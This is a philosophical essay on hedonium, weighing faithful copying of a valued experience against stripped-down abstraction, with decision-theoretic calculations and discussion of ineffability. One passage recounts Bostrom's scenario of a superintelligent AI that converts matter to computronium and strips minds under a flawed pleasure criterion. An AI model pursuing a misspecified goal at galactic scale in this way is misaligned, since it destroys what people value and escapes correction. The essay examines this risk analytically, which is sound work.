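# Hedonium and the unformulated details of valued states: copying against abstraction

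## Hedonium and two ways to specify a valued state

Hedonium is a hypothetical form of matter, arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible from the energy it uses. Nobody knows how to make it. Philosophers and writers on the far future use the idea to ask what would follow if pleasure were the only thing that mattered and engineers could produce it directly in computers, without the bodies and lives that have always come with it. According to the entry on the discussion site LessWrong, some people think a universe full of hedonium would be good, while others find it so undesirable that they use it as an argument against reducing all value to happiness.

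The natural starting point for a designer of hedonium is a state that somebody has actually enjoyed. The designer works out what made that state good and builds only that, saving the energy that the rest would have needed. This works if the designer's account of what made the state good is complete. Otherwise, the design may leave out something that mattered but that nobody had put into words. The alternative is to copy the whole state, including the parts that nobody can explain.

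### Hedonism, valence and utilitronium

By hedonism, philosophers usually mean hedonism about value, the view that pleasure is the only thing good in itself and pain the only thing bad in itself. Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* explains "in itself" by contrast with money, which is good only for what it can buy. Hedonists likewise think friendship, knowledge and health are good only for the pleasure they bring. Pleasure here includes the enjoyment of a fond memory as well as a massage. Hedonistic utilitarians add that the right action is the one that produces the greatest net happiness for everyone concerned, and they have the most reason to want hedonium. Few philosophers are hedonistic utilitarians, and the encyclopedia attributes this mainly to the view's hedonism and much less to its utilitarianism.

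The hedonistic utilitarian Jeremy Bentham (1748–1832) held that the source of a pleasure adds nothing to its value, so pleasure from push-pin, a parlour game, is worth as much as the same pleasure from poetry. If he was right, a designer of hedonium who can produce the feeling without the game or the poem loses nothing by leaving them out. His student John Stuart Mill disagreed and ranked the pleasures of the mind above those of the body. A designer who accepted Mill's view would have to keep more of the mind.

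Plato raised the same worry much earlier. In the *Philebus*, Socrates asks Protarchus to imagine a life of perfect pleasure with the mind of an oyster, and Protarchus gives up his hedonism. A modern hedonist can answer that pleasure is by definition a conscious experience, so an oyster that is aware of nothing has no pleasure. That seems a fair answer to Plato, but it does not settle how much of a mind must accompany a pleasure for someone to feel it, which a builder of hedonium would need to know.

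Valence, which philosophers also call "hedonic tone", is how good or bad an experience feels to the one who has it. Philosophers disagree about what it consists in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* distinguishes phenomenal accounts, on which pleasure is a matter of how a state feels, from attitudinal accounts, on which it is a matter of the subject's attitude. On one attitudinal account, a sensation is a pleasure if the person who has it believes she is having it and wants to be having it. To build a machine that feels pleasure, a phenomenalist needs only to produce the right feeling, by whatever means, whereas someone who accepts this attitudinal account needs a device that can form beliefs and desires about its own sensations.

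"Utilitronium" is a broader term than hedonium. AI Alignment Forum's *Utilitronium* defines it as relatively homogeneous matter optimised for maximum utility, where utility is whatever the optimiser values. For a machine that values only paperclips, utilitronium is paperclips. The definition does not require anyone to feel anything, a point a LessWrong contributor had made by January 2011 in distinguishing utilitronium from "orgasmium", another name for hedonium. Usage varies, though. EA Forum's *Hedonium* uses the word for whatever a utilitarian regards as the ultimate bearer of value, which for some utilitarians is the satisfaction of preferences. Qualia Computing's *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss* (2019) reserves it for matter and energy optimised for "raw bliss", which makes it a synonym for hedonium.

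The AI Alignment Forum entry also says that for more complex values, no homogeneous arrangement of matter is best. Someone who values friendship and understanding as well as pleasure therefore cannot find one ideal arrangement and repeat it, as a hedonist might hope to. Like the hedonist, she must still either describe the states she wants or copy them, but her description would be longer, so she could more easily leave something out.

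### From emulated brains to stripped ones

Carl Shulman introduced the word "hedonium" in March 2012 in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, a post on his blog, Reflective Disequilibrium. He asked how much pleasure, minus pain, a hedonistic utilitarian should expect from the future if humanity survives and spreads through the galaxy. The Sun puts out many times more energy than life on Earth uses, and animal nervous systems use only part of life's share, so very little of the Sun's energy supports pleasure as we know it. Highly efficient computers could emulate animal nervous systems (reproduce in software what they do) using much less energy than the animals need.

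Shulman wrote that, on "particular accounts" of why pleasure and pain matter, one could go further and streamline conscious software until it had "just the right features" to produce the most pleasure or pain from a given amount of computing hardware. Hedonium is hardware optimised for the most pleasure per unit of energy. He called hardware optimised for pain dolorium.

Someone who emulates a nervous system changes what it is made of but keeps its organisation. She must believe that the organisation is what counts and that her emulation captures enough of it. She needs a theory of pleasure only if she goes on to streamline the emulation, because she then has to decide which features are the right ones to keep, and different theories would pick different features. Shulman acknowledges this with the phrase "particular accounts".

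The arithmetic rewards streamlining. Shulman estimated the net pleasure of a colonised galaxy as the expected amount of hedonium times its yield, minus the expected amount of dolorium times *its* yield. If E₁ and E₂ are the energy that goes into each, and H and D are the pleasure and pain per joule, the total is

E₁ × H − E₂ × D.

His default guess was that H equals D, since pleasure and pain depend equally on conscious reflection, memory and connections to decision-making, to whatever extent they depend on them at all. He set aside how evolution has distributed pleasure and pain among animals. In an animal they steer behaviour towards reproduction, but in hedonium pleasure has no function and the designer simply sets it to maximum. H matters for the present question because every feature that a designer can drop without losing pleasure saves energy and so raises H. Over a galaxy's worth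 of energy, even a small rise in H adds an enormous amount of pleasure.

Two years later, in *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in more detail what might be lost. He was considering the plan of controlling a very powerful AI by writing out its goals explicitly. To code even a short goal such as "Maximise the balance of pleasure over pain", programmers would have to tell the AI how to recognise pleasure, and for that they might first have to solve several old problems in the philosophy of mind. If they gave the AI a definition and let it work, Bostrom suggests, it might convert matter into computronium, meaning matter organised for computation, and run digital minds on it in states of euphoria. It would then look for ways to use less computation.

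It would start with whole faculties. The AI might simulate only the brain's reward circuitry and leave out memory, sensory perception, executive function (roughly, planning and self-control) and language. What remained it could run more cheaply. Bostrom suggests that it might

- simulate the minds at a coarse level, reproducing what the larger parts of a brain do and skipping the lower-level processes in the neurons;
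- replace computations that recur often with a lookup table, so that the machine fetches a stored answer where it would otherwise have worked one out;
- let many minds share most of their underlying machinery, so that an extra mind costs little.

The AI would accept a shortcut only if it lost no pleasure by the AI's own definition. Yet in Bostrom's example the AI deletes memory and decision-making, both of which Shulman thought pleasure might involve. Whether deleting them loses any pleasure depends on which account of pleasure is true.

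Even if such tricks did greatly increase the quantity of pleasure, Bostrom thinks it unclear how desirable that would be. He worries more that the AI's criterion might be wrong. The AI would then discard something inessential by its own criterion but essential by "the criteria implicit in our human values", and would fill the universe with processes that are "unconscious and completely worthless". He compares the result to a smiley-face sticker photocopied trillions of times and pasted across the galaxies. The AI would find such an error hard to detect because it would measure its success with the same faulty criterion, and the machines would contain no conscious beings who could object.

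### A happiest hour, copied or rebuilt

A woman's happiest hour might be one she spends on a harbour wall with her daughter, who came out of hospital that morning after a long illness. They share a bag of chips in the sun. Asked later what made the hour so good, she mentions relief, her daughter's company, the warmth, and having nothing to do next. All of that is true, but she leaves out a lot, including some fear still mixed in with the relief, a joke that was funny only because of another joke twenty years earlier, and the way her attention kept leaving her daughter's face and coming back to it. Other things may have mattered to the hour that neither she nor anyone else could put into words.

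This hour is an exemplar, an actual valued state that someone uses to specify what to produce. They can use it in two ways.

Faithful reproduction means copying the exemplar with every detail that might plausibly matter, which does not require knowing why the hour was good. The copyist does have to choose a level of detail, which could be molecules, neurons, or the functions of whole parts of the brain. The copyist also has to decide whether to copy only what is inside the woman's skull or to include some of the harbour around her.

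Idealised abstraction means describing what made the hour good and building only what the description includes. For a hedonist, the description might be just "an hour of very high valence". Someone with wider values might use the woman's own list of relief, company, warmth and leisure. Neither description mentions the fear or the old joke, so neither builder includes them.

An unformulated detail is a property of the hour that may matter but that nobody has stated, or perhaps can state. A copyist who works at a fine enough grain preserves the detail and an abstractor loses it, in both cases without anyone noticing.

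In practice the two methods overlap. An emulation that omits the chemistry of individual neurons is still a copy, but its maker has assumed that the omitted details make no difference. A copyist also wouldn't reproduce the position of every fish in the harbour, so she too relies on some idea of what could be relevant. The methods differ mainly in how they treat a detail when nobody knows whether it matters. The copyist keeps it until she has a good reason to drop it, while the abstractor leaves it out until somebody gives a reason to include it.

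The question came up in roughly this form in 2015, in the comments on *Hedonium's semantic problem*, a LessWrong post by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong. Armstrong (2015) imagined a naive version of hedonium, similar to the harbour example but on a larger scale, in which the supreme moment of the most joyful person who ever lived is copied until it fills the cosmos. He argued that such a state would need a far richer relationship with a world than its designers suppose. One commenter concluded that people can specify a thing they do not understand by pointing at it, but that whoever then strips away its details risks losing something relevant. Another replied that if happiness turned out to need a complicated mind, this would only limit how densely anyone could pack the universe with pleasure, and that the mind might be no more complicated than an animal's.

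Copying limits the density of pleasure, and the limit could be severe. Suppose, for illustration, that a copy of the harbour hour takes 1,000 units of energy to run and a stripped version takes one, and that each contains the same amount of pleasure if it works. Suppose also that the copy is certain to work, while the stripped version works with probability q. Then 1,000 units of energy produce one good hour by copying and an expected 1,000 × q good hours by stripping, so stripping produces more expected pleasure whenever q is above one in a thousand. A hedonist who was 99 per cent sure that the stripped version felt nothing would still expect ten times as much pleasure from spending the energy on stripped versions as from spending it on the copy.

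This startling result depends on several assumptions that a critic could reject. One is that a thousand identical hours are a thousand times as good as one. Another is that a failed design is worth nothing, though a badly made mind might conceivably suffer. A third is that pleasure was all that was good about the hour on the harbour wall, which the woman herself might well deny. The average also obscures how lopsided the gamble is. Every stripped mind would have the same design, so if we are 99 per cent confident that the design is empty, by far the most likely outcome is a universe with no pleasure anywhere.

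## The argument for copying what we cannot describe

A designer can avoid this gamble by copying. The case for it comes from the commenter under Armstrong's post who recommended pointing, in reply to a reader who thought it too early to discuss happiness at all, since nobody understands consciousness. The reasoning has four premises:

1. People can specify a thing by pointing at it, without knowing how it works.
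2. The thing they point at may turn out, on reflection, to be important.
3. A reproduction that leaves out nothing plausibly relevant is reliably like the original in what people care about, even if they cannot say what that is or why they care about it.
4. Anyone who removes details risks losing something relevant that nobody could have specified more clearly than by pointing.

The obvious conclusion is that a builder should copy the whole state, though the commenter did not say what anyone should build.

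From the 1790s the Royal Navy issued lemon juice to its sailors, and scurvy all but disappeared from its ships. Nobody knew about vitamin C, but the navy could prevent scurvy by ordering more lemons. In the 1860s it switched to limes from the West Indies. Limes are at least as acidic as lemons, and doctors commonly credited the acid in the juice, so the switch kept the property they thought mattered. But it lost most of the vitamin C, and the navy's Arctic expedition of 1875–76, which carried lime juice, suffered a severe outbreak. Once chemists isolated vitamin C, around 1930, people knew which part of the lemon to keep, and a small tablet now prevents scurvy without any fruit.

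It is hard to deny that a valued state may prove important, or that removing parts of it carries some risk. The claims about pointing and the reliability of copies are easier to challenge, as is the step from a risk of loss to the decision to copy.

### What pointing picks out

In *Philosophical Investigations*, Ludwig Wittgenstein (1953) asks how anyone could define the number two by pointing at two nuts and saying "That is called 'two'". A listener who does not know what the speaker means to name might think "two" is the name of that group of nuts. If the speaker points at a man and gives his name, the listener might take it for the name of a colour or a race. Wittgenstein concludes that a definition by pointing "can be variously interpreted in every case".

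The speaker can try to prevent the mistake by saying "This *number* is called 'two'", but then the listener has to understand "number", which also needs explaining. Concentrating harder does not help either. Wittgenstein asks his reader to point at a piece of paper, then at its shape, then at its colour, and to say what changed. Jeff Speaks (2007), in *Wittgenstein on naming and ostensive definition*, takes the lesson to be that naming requires too much skill with language to be the basis of that skill. People can point successfully because they share training and habits.

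Suppose the woman on the harbour wall asks a builder for "more of that". He might think she wants more relief, and make children ill so that their mothers feel relieved when the children recover. Wittgenstein remarks that a listener shows how he has understood a definition by how he then uses the word. A teacher can notice when a pupil uses a word wrongly and correct him, but if the builder is working on the scale of a galaxy, his misunderstanding might not show until he has built the wrong thing.

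W. V. Quine described a related difficulty. A linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word might mean a rabbit, an attached part of a rabbit, or a brief stage in a rabbit's history. The linguist cannot settle the meaning by pointing, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts and its present stage. Likewise, the woman who points at her hour also points at each second of it and each region of her brain. A builder trying to save energy has a motive to choose the smallest of these.

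Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam were more optimistic about pointing. They argued in the 1970s that people who name gold from a few samples are naming whatever shares the samples' underlying nature, even if nobody discovers that nature for centuries. Putnam imagined a planet with rivers of a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical make-up. He argued that this liquid is not water, and was not water even in 1750, when no chemist could have told the two apart. If "that kind of happiness" works the way "gold" does, the woman can refer to a state whose nature nobody knows. A stripped mind might then give every outward sign of her happiness without having it, just as Putnam's liquid looks and tastes like water without being water.

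But a gold ring is also a sample of metal, of jewellery and of yellow things. Someone who uses it to name gold must have some thought about which kind she means, such as "the stuff this is made of". Philosophers of language call this the qua problem, from the Latin for "as", because she has to pick out the ring *as* a sample of one kind. The harbour hour is likewise a sample of pleasure, of relief, of family life and of activity in a human brain. Happiness may also lack a single underlying nature. "Jade" turned out to cover two different minerals, and "happiness" might cover the warmth of the sun and relief about a daughter, with no single thing in both that a designer could extract.

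The commenter was therefore right that people can specify a thing without knowing how it works. But they need to know roughly what sort of thing they mean, and the builder must understand them to mean the same sort of thing.

### Ordering something exactly like the sample

Copying everything seems to avoid this problem, because a builder who reproduces all the properties of the hour will include the ones the woman had in mind, even if he doesn't know which they are. A story in the philosopher Nelson Goodman's *Ways of Worldmaking* raises a difficulty for this idea. Mrs Tricias chooses a fabric from an upholsterer's sample book and orders enough for a chair and a sofa, insisting that it be exactly like the sample. The shop sends her several hundred pieces measuring two inches by three, with zigzag edges. Months later, she chooses a cupcake at a bakery and orders enough for fifty guests. The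 baker's husband runs the textile shop and has warned his wife about this customer, so the bakery delivers one huge cake.

Goodman concludes that a sample is a sample of only some of its properties. A sample of all its properties, he says, would be "a sample of nothing but itself". The swatch is a sample of colour and texture but not of size. The cupcake is a sample of size too, but not of its date of baking. Mrs Tricias ordered two weeks ahead, and would have complained even more if she had received fifty cupcakes as old as the sample.

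A copy in every respect would have to be the original hour, which happened once, on a particular afternoon. A builder who repeats it a trillion times has already decided that its date and uniqueness do not matter. He must also decide whether the hour is like cloth, which can be cut to any length, or like a cupcake, which must be copied whole. A hedonist treats pleasure like cloth, as something that comes in amounts, and would gladly copy only the best minute, over and over. Someone who thinks the hour was good as a whole, including its slow start, would object, as Mrs Tricias did when she ordered cloth and received a heap of little squares.

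A copyist can therefore work with a much rougher idea of what matters than an abstractor can, since she has to list only the properties that could not plausibly count, such as the date. Her mistakes are also usually less serious, because keeping an unnecessary property wastes some energy, whereas an abstractor who leaves out a necessary one may lose everything.

Even with the right list, she might fail to reproduce what people care about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Goodman's Aesthetics* explains that Goodman also divided the arts by what counts as a genuine instance of a work. He calls painting autographic because even the most exact duplicate is not genuine. Only the canvas that Raphael painted in 1505 is the *Madonna del Granduca*. Etching is also autographic, but a work can have many originals if they all come from the artist's own plate. Music is allographic because any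 performance that follows the score is a performance of the work, no matter who printed the score or when the players learned it. The score also leaves some things open, such as the cadenza, which performers may choose themselves.

The harbour hour might resemble the painting. If it was precious partly because a real daughter had actually recovered, a perfect copy of the woman's brain would lack something she cared about. If the hour is more like a symphony, a copy preserves its value, but so does anything else that follows the score, and a designer who had the score could safely leave out the rest. The argument for copying is therefore strongest for a good that people can repeat but nobody has specified. Pleasure is such a good on the hedonist's own view, since she thinks more of it is always possible and must admit that nobody yet knows what produces it.

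### From a risk of loss to a decision

Even if copies keep what matters and stripping puts it at risk, it does not follow that anyone should copy, because copies use more energy. Suppose a unit of energy produces 1 unit of value when used for copies. When used for a stripped design, it produces *k* units if the design keeps what matters, which has probability *p*, and nothing otherwise. For the design to keep what matters, the stripped mind must feel pleasure, and pleasure must have been all that mattered about the original. Someone who gives each of these conditions an independent chance of one in ten should put *p* at 0.01.

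With *k* = 1,000 and *p* = 0.01, as in the harbour example, stripping again has 10 times the expected value of copying. That result assumes that value is proportional to the amount of pleasure. Someone who thinks that each repetition adds less than the one before might say that value grows as the square root of the amount. A successful stripped design would then be worth √1,000, or about 32, times as much as the copies. Its expected value would be about 0.01 × 32 = 0.32 times that of copying, which makes copying about three times as good.

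The builder can also divide his energy between copies and stripped designs. On the linear view this gains him nothing. On the square-root view even a cautious builder does best to put about 9 per cent into stripped designs and the rest into copies, for an expected value of 1.04. The copies protect him if the stripped designs fail, and the small share in stripped designs gives him a chance of a much larger total.

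He would do better still if he could learn whether the stripped design keeps what matters before he commits himself. He would then build it in the one case in a hundred where it does, and copy in the other ninety-nine. On the linear view, his expected value would be 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 1 = 10.99.

| What the builder does | Linear value | Square-root value |
|---|---|---|
| Copies with all the energy | 1 | 1 |
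| Strips with all the energy | 10 | 0.32 |
| Divides the energy in the best proportion | 10 (all stripped) | 1.04 (9 per cent stripped) |
| Finds out first, at no cost | 10.99 | 1.31 |

Finding out takes time, and the builder loses energy as the stars burn. To know the answer, a builder who holds the linear view should accept losing up to 9 per cent of his energy, and one who holds the square-root view up to about 37 per cent. The second figure is higher because, without knowing, a builder with the square-root view would put only a small part of his energy into stripped designs and so give up most of the possible gain.

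It may be impossible to find out whether a design keeps what matters, because a test seems to require a description of what matters, which nobody has. Yet even a poor test could change the decision. Suppose a test passes every good design and one in five empty ones. A design that started with a 1 per cent chance of being good would have about a 5 per cent chance after passing. On the square-root view, stripping is better whenever this chance, *p*, exceeds 1/√*k*, which is about 3 per cent here, so the builder should now strip.

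The builder can find out which details matter before filling the galaxy with copies. He only needs to keep the exemplar, or one good recording of it, and leave most of his energy unused. He has an excellent reason to keep an archive, because he can strip a copy later but cannot recover a lost detail from a stripped design. This is a poor reason to mass-produce copies, however, because he cannot recover the energy he uses to make them either.

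The square-root view also makes the choice of whether to copy the harbour hour depend on how much happiness there is in galaxies that the builder will never see, which seems to be the wrong sort of reason. Suppose that a million units of value already exist elsewhere in the universe. Adding one unit raises the square root of the total from 1,000 to about 1,000.0005, while adding a thousand units raises it to about 1,000.5. One chance in a hundred of the larger gain is worth 0.005, ten times as much as the certain gain of 0.0005, so stripping is better again.

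The builder could avoid this by keeping value linear and being cautious about the gamble itself. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that a rational person may give the worse outcomes of a gamble extra weight, beyond how bad they are. If the builder counts a chance *p* of doing better as only *p*², the stripped design is worth 0.0001 × 1,000 = 0.1, and he should copy, no matter how much happiness exists elsewhere. Orthodox decision theorists reject such weightings, so a hedonist who copies for this reason accepts a controversial theory of rational choice as well as a controversial theory of value.

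### Removing one component at a time

In practice, a designer would probably remove one component at a time rather than go straight from a whole copy to something that needs a thousandth of the energy. Suppose that removing a component multiplies the output from each unit of energy by *g*, and that the component has probability *r* of being inessential. On the linear view, she should remove it only if *g* × *r* is greater than 1.

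Equivalently, she should remove a component only if the chance that it is essential is smaller than its share of the energy. She should remove a component that takes half the energy if it is more likely than not to be inessential, but keep one that takes 1 per cent unless she is more than 99 per cent sure that it does nothing important. Even a hedonist who is indifferent to risk should therefore copy details that take little energy unless she is almost certain they are inessential, and the case for copying them needs no special view of value or rationality.

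The rule assumes that removing an essential component destroys all the value. If half the value would survive, the designer should remove a component that uses half the energy, however likely it is to be essential, because removing it cannot lower the expected total value.

A series of individually sensible removals can also produce a design that is probably worthless. Suppose a designer considers ten components in turn. Each takes a sixth of the energy the design is using at that point, and each has an independent 90 per cent chance of being inessential. Removing one multiplies the expected output by 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08, so she removes all ten, which more than doubles her expected output. But the design has value only if all ten were inessential, and the chance of that is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. A designer who held the square-root view would remove none of them, since √1.2 × 0.9 is slightly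 less than 1.

In practice the risks of removing different components would not be independent. If one theory of pleasure implies that memory, language and self-control all matter and its rival implies that none of them does, then removing all three is hardly riskier than removing one. Components can also substitute for each other, so a brain might need only one of two systems, either of which would do, to support an experience. A designer who tested each removal separately would find both harmless, but removing both systems together would destroy the experience.

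### Hedonists who doubt hedonism

Perhaps no actual hedonist would make the linear bet. Hedonistic utilitarians who write about the far future often take seriously the possibility that their own moral theory is false. One philosopher, who leans towards the view that several things besides pleasure make a life go well, hopes that they would therefore decline to replace rich, happy lives with a bland universe of hedonium.

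A hedonist might have doubts beyond whether pleasure is the only good thing. Some people think that individuals are what fundamentally matters, and that pleasure matters because it makes things better for them. It is unclear whether a scrap of hedonium is an individual whose life could go better. This view fits some theories of well-being better than others. It seems natural to say that knowledge has value in a human being but not in a language model, and odder to say that a real pleasure has value in a human being but not in something that exists for a moment. Still, a hedonist might give the view some weight.

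If she handles her moral uncertainty by maximising expected value across theories, hedonium becomes harder to avoid. Suppose she is certain that hedonium would feel pleasure, is 80 per cent confident in hedonism, and gives the other 20 per cent to a theory on which only rich lives have value. Set the scale so that the rich lives she could support with a unit of energy are worth 1 on both theories, and suppose that the same energy's worth of hedonium is worth 1,000 on hedonism and nothing on the other theory. The expected value of hedonium is then 800, and that of rich lives is 1. By the same method, even someone who was only 1 per cent confident in hedonism should build hedonium, since its expected value would be 10 and that of rich lives would still be 1.

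Taking the square root of the amounts does not help a convinced hedonist, because hedonium still comes to about 25. If she instead applies Buchak's kind of caution by squaring the probability, hedonium comes to 640. She might object that the two theories have no common scale, and put them on an equal footing by scoring each theory's best option 1 and its worst 0. Hedonium then scores 0.8 and rich lives 0.2. Rescaling protects rich lives only from people who are less than half convinced of hedonism, and the worry was about people who are more convinced than that.

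The reply could work if value has a limit. Suppose that there is a ceiling on how good pleasure can make the universe, and that hedonium would come very close to it if hedonism is true. Rich lives are then the better choice if the fraction of the ceiling they would reach is greater than the probability that hedonium is valuable. For the hedonist who is 80 per cent confident, a universe of rich lives would have to be more than 80 per cent as good as any universe could be. She can believe that, but then she must accept that making another billion people happy in such a universe would do very little good, which many utilitarians would find harder to accept than hedonium.

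She could also divide the universe's energy among her theories in proportion to her confidence in each. A fifth would then go to rich lives, which would be a considerable concession, but the rest would still go to hedonium.

The reply is most convincing about people who already exist. Most moral theories condemn killing people to make room for something else, and a hedonist would give up very little by respecting them, since the Sun is only one of at least a hundred billion stars in the galaxy. Her doubts give her a strong reason to leave the Earth alone, but less reason to avoid building hedonium around distant, lifeless stars, where she would not be replacing anyone.

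## Kinds of detail that escape description

Even around distant, lifeless stars, a builder of hedonium has to decide what her design can leave out. How much she should worry about a missing detail depends on why it is missing. The woman on the harbour wall might fail to mention something about her happiest hour for any of four reasons:

- Nobody noticed it. Her breathing slowed until it matched her daughter's, and neither of them was thinking about breathing.
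- She noticed it but had no words fine enough. The water was a particular grey-green, and her daughter's voice was hoarse in a way she could hear but not specify.
- It belonged to a skill. She could tell from her daughter's face that the girl was tired but no longer in pain, and she could not have said how.
- She could describe it but not say whether it counted. She might list the fear, the chips and the sun, and still have no rule for telling which of them made the hour good.

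Breathing is easy to describe once somebody thinks of it. A strap around each chest would have recorded both rhythms, and the woman could then have added the match between them to her list. Vitamin C was a detail of this sort until chemists isolated it. Researchers can keep finding such details, but a designer can never be sure that none remain.

### Shades and pitches

A bigger vocabulary would not let us fully describe the water or the voice, for a reason the philosopher Diana Raffman gave in the 1990s. People can tell apart far more shades and pitches than they can remember. A trained listener can detect a difference of about a twentieth of a semitone between two notes played in quick succession, so she can distinguish about 240 pitches in an octave for which a pianist has twelve names. If she hears one of the 240 on its own an hour later, she cannot say which it is. To use a name, she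 has to recognise the pitch when she hears it again, so she could not reliably apply most of the 240 names even if somebody invented them.

Some philosophers think our concepts can capture such shades. Mandik (2010) suggests that someone who sees one colour as darker than another is applying the concept "darker than", which does not require a separate concept for each shade. This would help a designer who still had sample tiles, since she could specify the water as a little greener than one tile and a little darker than another. Without the tiles, her description would be useless. Raffman seems to be right that people discriminate more finely than they remember or categorise, and Mandik himself cites evidence for this from several senses.

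So the woman does not know everything about what she experienced in that hour. Roden, in *Nature's Dark Domain*, argues that some features of experience are "dark", meaning that people have them but cannot grasp them by reflecting on their experience. He counts these very fine shades among them.

But numbers may record details that are too fine for words. An electronic tuner can record a pitch as 443 hertz, and a camera can store a colour as three numbers. These instruments measure sound and light, but a builder would need a similar record of what happened in the woman's brain. Nobody can make one in enough detail yet, though Raffman's argument gives no reason to think it impossible.

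### Counting what a report loses

Ji, Elmoznino and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Richness and Ineffability for Phenomenally Conscious States*, measure in bits how much a report leaves out. They define the richness of a kind of experience as its entropy, H(X), which is the average number of yes-or-no questions that someone would need to ask to find out which experience of that kind a person is having. Ineffability is the uncertainty that remains once the person has given a report, Y:

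H(X|Y) = H(X) − I(X;Y),

where I(X;Y) is the information that the experience and the report share.

Suppose the water could have appeared in any of eight equally likely shades. Identifying the shade takes three yes-or-no questions, so the richness is 3 bits. If the woman calls four of the shades "green" and the other four "grey", her word conveys 1 bit, and the ineffability is the remaining 2 bits. If she could hand over an exact record of the shade, the ineffability would be zero.

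Oddly, this definition gives a score of zero to any report that goes with only one experience, even if the report doesn't describe what the experience was like. Ji and colleagues imagine that whenever Alice thinks and talks about tennis, Bob almost always thinks about Beethoven. Anyone who knew this could work out Alice's topic from Bob's, even though their thoughts have nothing in common. Similarly, someone with recordings of the woman's whole life, labelled by how happy she was, could use the phrase "my happiest hour" to find the right one, but a builder without the recordings would learn almost nothing from it.

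For communication between people, they therefore prefer Kolmogorov complexity. The richness of a state *x* is then K(x), the length of the shortest computer program that outputs *x*, and its ineffability given a report *y* is K(x|y), the length of the shortest program that outputs *x* given *y* as input. If *y* is a copy of *x*, K(x|y) is practically zero. If *y* is only a pointing finger, K(x|y) is nearly as large as K(x). This exposes a gap in the four-premise argument for copying. Pointing can tell a builder which state to reproduce, but he can't reproduce it without access to the state or a recording of it.

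A hedonium designer is trying to save energy, so she should not assume that a short program will use little of it, because a few lines of code can take centuries to run.

Ji and colleagues also suggest why so much gets lost. The activity of all the neurons in a brain at one moment is a point in an enormous space of possible states, and over time the brain traces a path through this space. Some patterns of activity, called attractors, are stable, and nearby states drift towards them as a marble rolls to the bottom of a bowl. According to the theory of consciousness they draw on, only patterns that last for roughly a tenth of a second or more become available for speech and long-term memory. The systems that produce speech would then receive the attractor (A) but not the path that led to it (X).

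The attractor a brain reaches carries less information than the path it took there. The path determines the attractor, but many paths lead to the same one, just as a marble at the bottom of a bowl could have started anywhere on the rim. So H(X) = H(A) + H(X|A), where X is the path, A is the attractor, and the last term is greater than zero. Putting the attractor into words can only lose more information. A description of 500 characters holds at most 4,000 bits, whereas a brain has something like 100 billion neurons.

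*Wanting to Be Understood Explains the Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (2025) puts the flow through the optic nerve at tens of megabits per second and the limit of conscious report at a few hundred bits per second. At 30 megabits per second in and 300 bits per second out, the woman would need 100,000 hours, or more than eleven years of talking day and night, to report one hour of vision alone. This exaggerates how much of her experience she leaves out, since much of the signal is repetitive and much of it probably never becomes conscious.

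Philosophers dispute whether the lost information was part of her experience at all. Some think consciousness contains much more than working memory can hold, while others think it contains no more than that. Ji and colleagues leave both possibilities open. A designer who held the second view might keep the attractors and discard the paths, but would still need more than the woman's words.

The number of bits a description omits also does not measure how much the omission matters. Ji and colleagues cite an experiment by Bathellier and colleagues (2012) on the auditory cortex of mice, in which small groups of neurons each had only one to three patterns of response, with abrupt switches between them. A simple classifier given only each group's pattern could identify the sound the mouse had heard 86.2 per cent of the time, compared with 87.3 per cent when given the full activity. Nearly all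 the discarded detail was useless for telling the sounds apart, though it could still have mattered for something else, such as how pleasant they were. A designer who is told that a report omits billions of bits therefore does not yet know whether it omits anything important.

### Skills that nobody can spell out

In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the standard account of the kind of knowledge the woman uses to read her daughter's face, writing that "we can know more than we can tell." We can recognise a friend's face among thousands but usually cannot say how. The police can help a witness build a likeness from pictures of noses and mouths, but she still cannot say how she matches the pictures to her memory.

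Polanyi thought that skilled people rely on many details without attending to them. A pianist who starts to think about her fingers may have to stop playing. This makes it hard to get a full description of the harbour hour. If a researcher had asked the woman to notice which muscles in her daughter's face she was relying on, she might have listed the details better, but the effort might have made the hour itself worse. A brain recording that did not require her attention would avoid this problem.

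But someone else can sometimes describe what a skilled person cannot. Polanyi worked out that cyclists keep their balance by steering, for a given angle of lean, along a curve whose sharpness is inversely proportional to the square of their speed. Few cyclists know this rule, and knowing it would not teach anyone to ride, but an engineer could use it to build a bicycle that balances itself. Similarly, a builder of minds has to make something that can read the daughter's face, but does not have to learn to read it himself.

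His difficulty is that an explanation of the woman's skill may need almost as much detail as the skill itself. A short formula can describe balance because the physics is simple. Her ability to read one particular face probably depends on thousands of past occasions, whose effects are spread across the connections in her brain. The most accurate explanation might be a list of those connections and their strengths, and a builder who worked from that list would be making a copy.

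*Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) offers a conjecture about why some skills are hard to put into words. In one model of how brains combine ideas, each combination blends its parts, and separating them again introduces noise, which grows as combinations are nested. Knowledge stored this way would be hard to put into words, while the same knowledge stored as an exact record of how its parts relate would not. Part of what Polanyi called ineffable would then come from how the brain reads what it has stored, not from knowledge as such. If the conjecture is right, it should worry a designer who hopes to remove one part of a happy memory and keep the rest, because the parts may not exist separately.

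### Descriptions without a rule

Suppose researchers have now described everything about the hour, down to the breathing and the connections, and the designer wants to know which details made it good. The philosopher John McDowell suggested in 1981 that there may be no general answer she could write down.

McDowell started from supervenience, the principle that two hours cannot differ in how good they are unless they also differ in some other way. Most philosophers accept this. He pointed out that good hours might still have nothing in common that anyone could state without using words like "good". A reader who did not already understand goodness could study a list of a million good hours, described in purely descriptive terms, and might still be unable to tell whether the next hour belonged on it. Philosophers call this the shapelessness of value.

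Väyrynen, in *Shapelessness in Context*, stresses that shapelessness is a claim about what is possible in principle. It requires that there be no pattern, not even one too complicated for anyone to grasp. He finds no direct argument for this in the literature, and notes that McDowell claimed only to be removing a "prejudice" against it. Väyrynen thinks that, for all he knows, shapelessness may be true or false.

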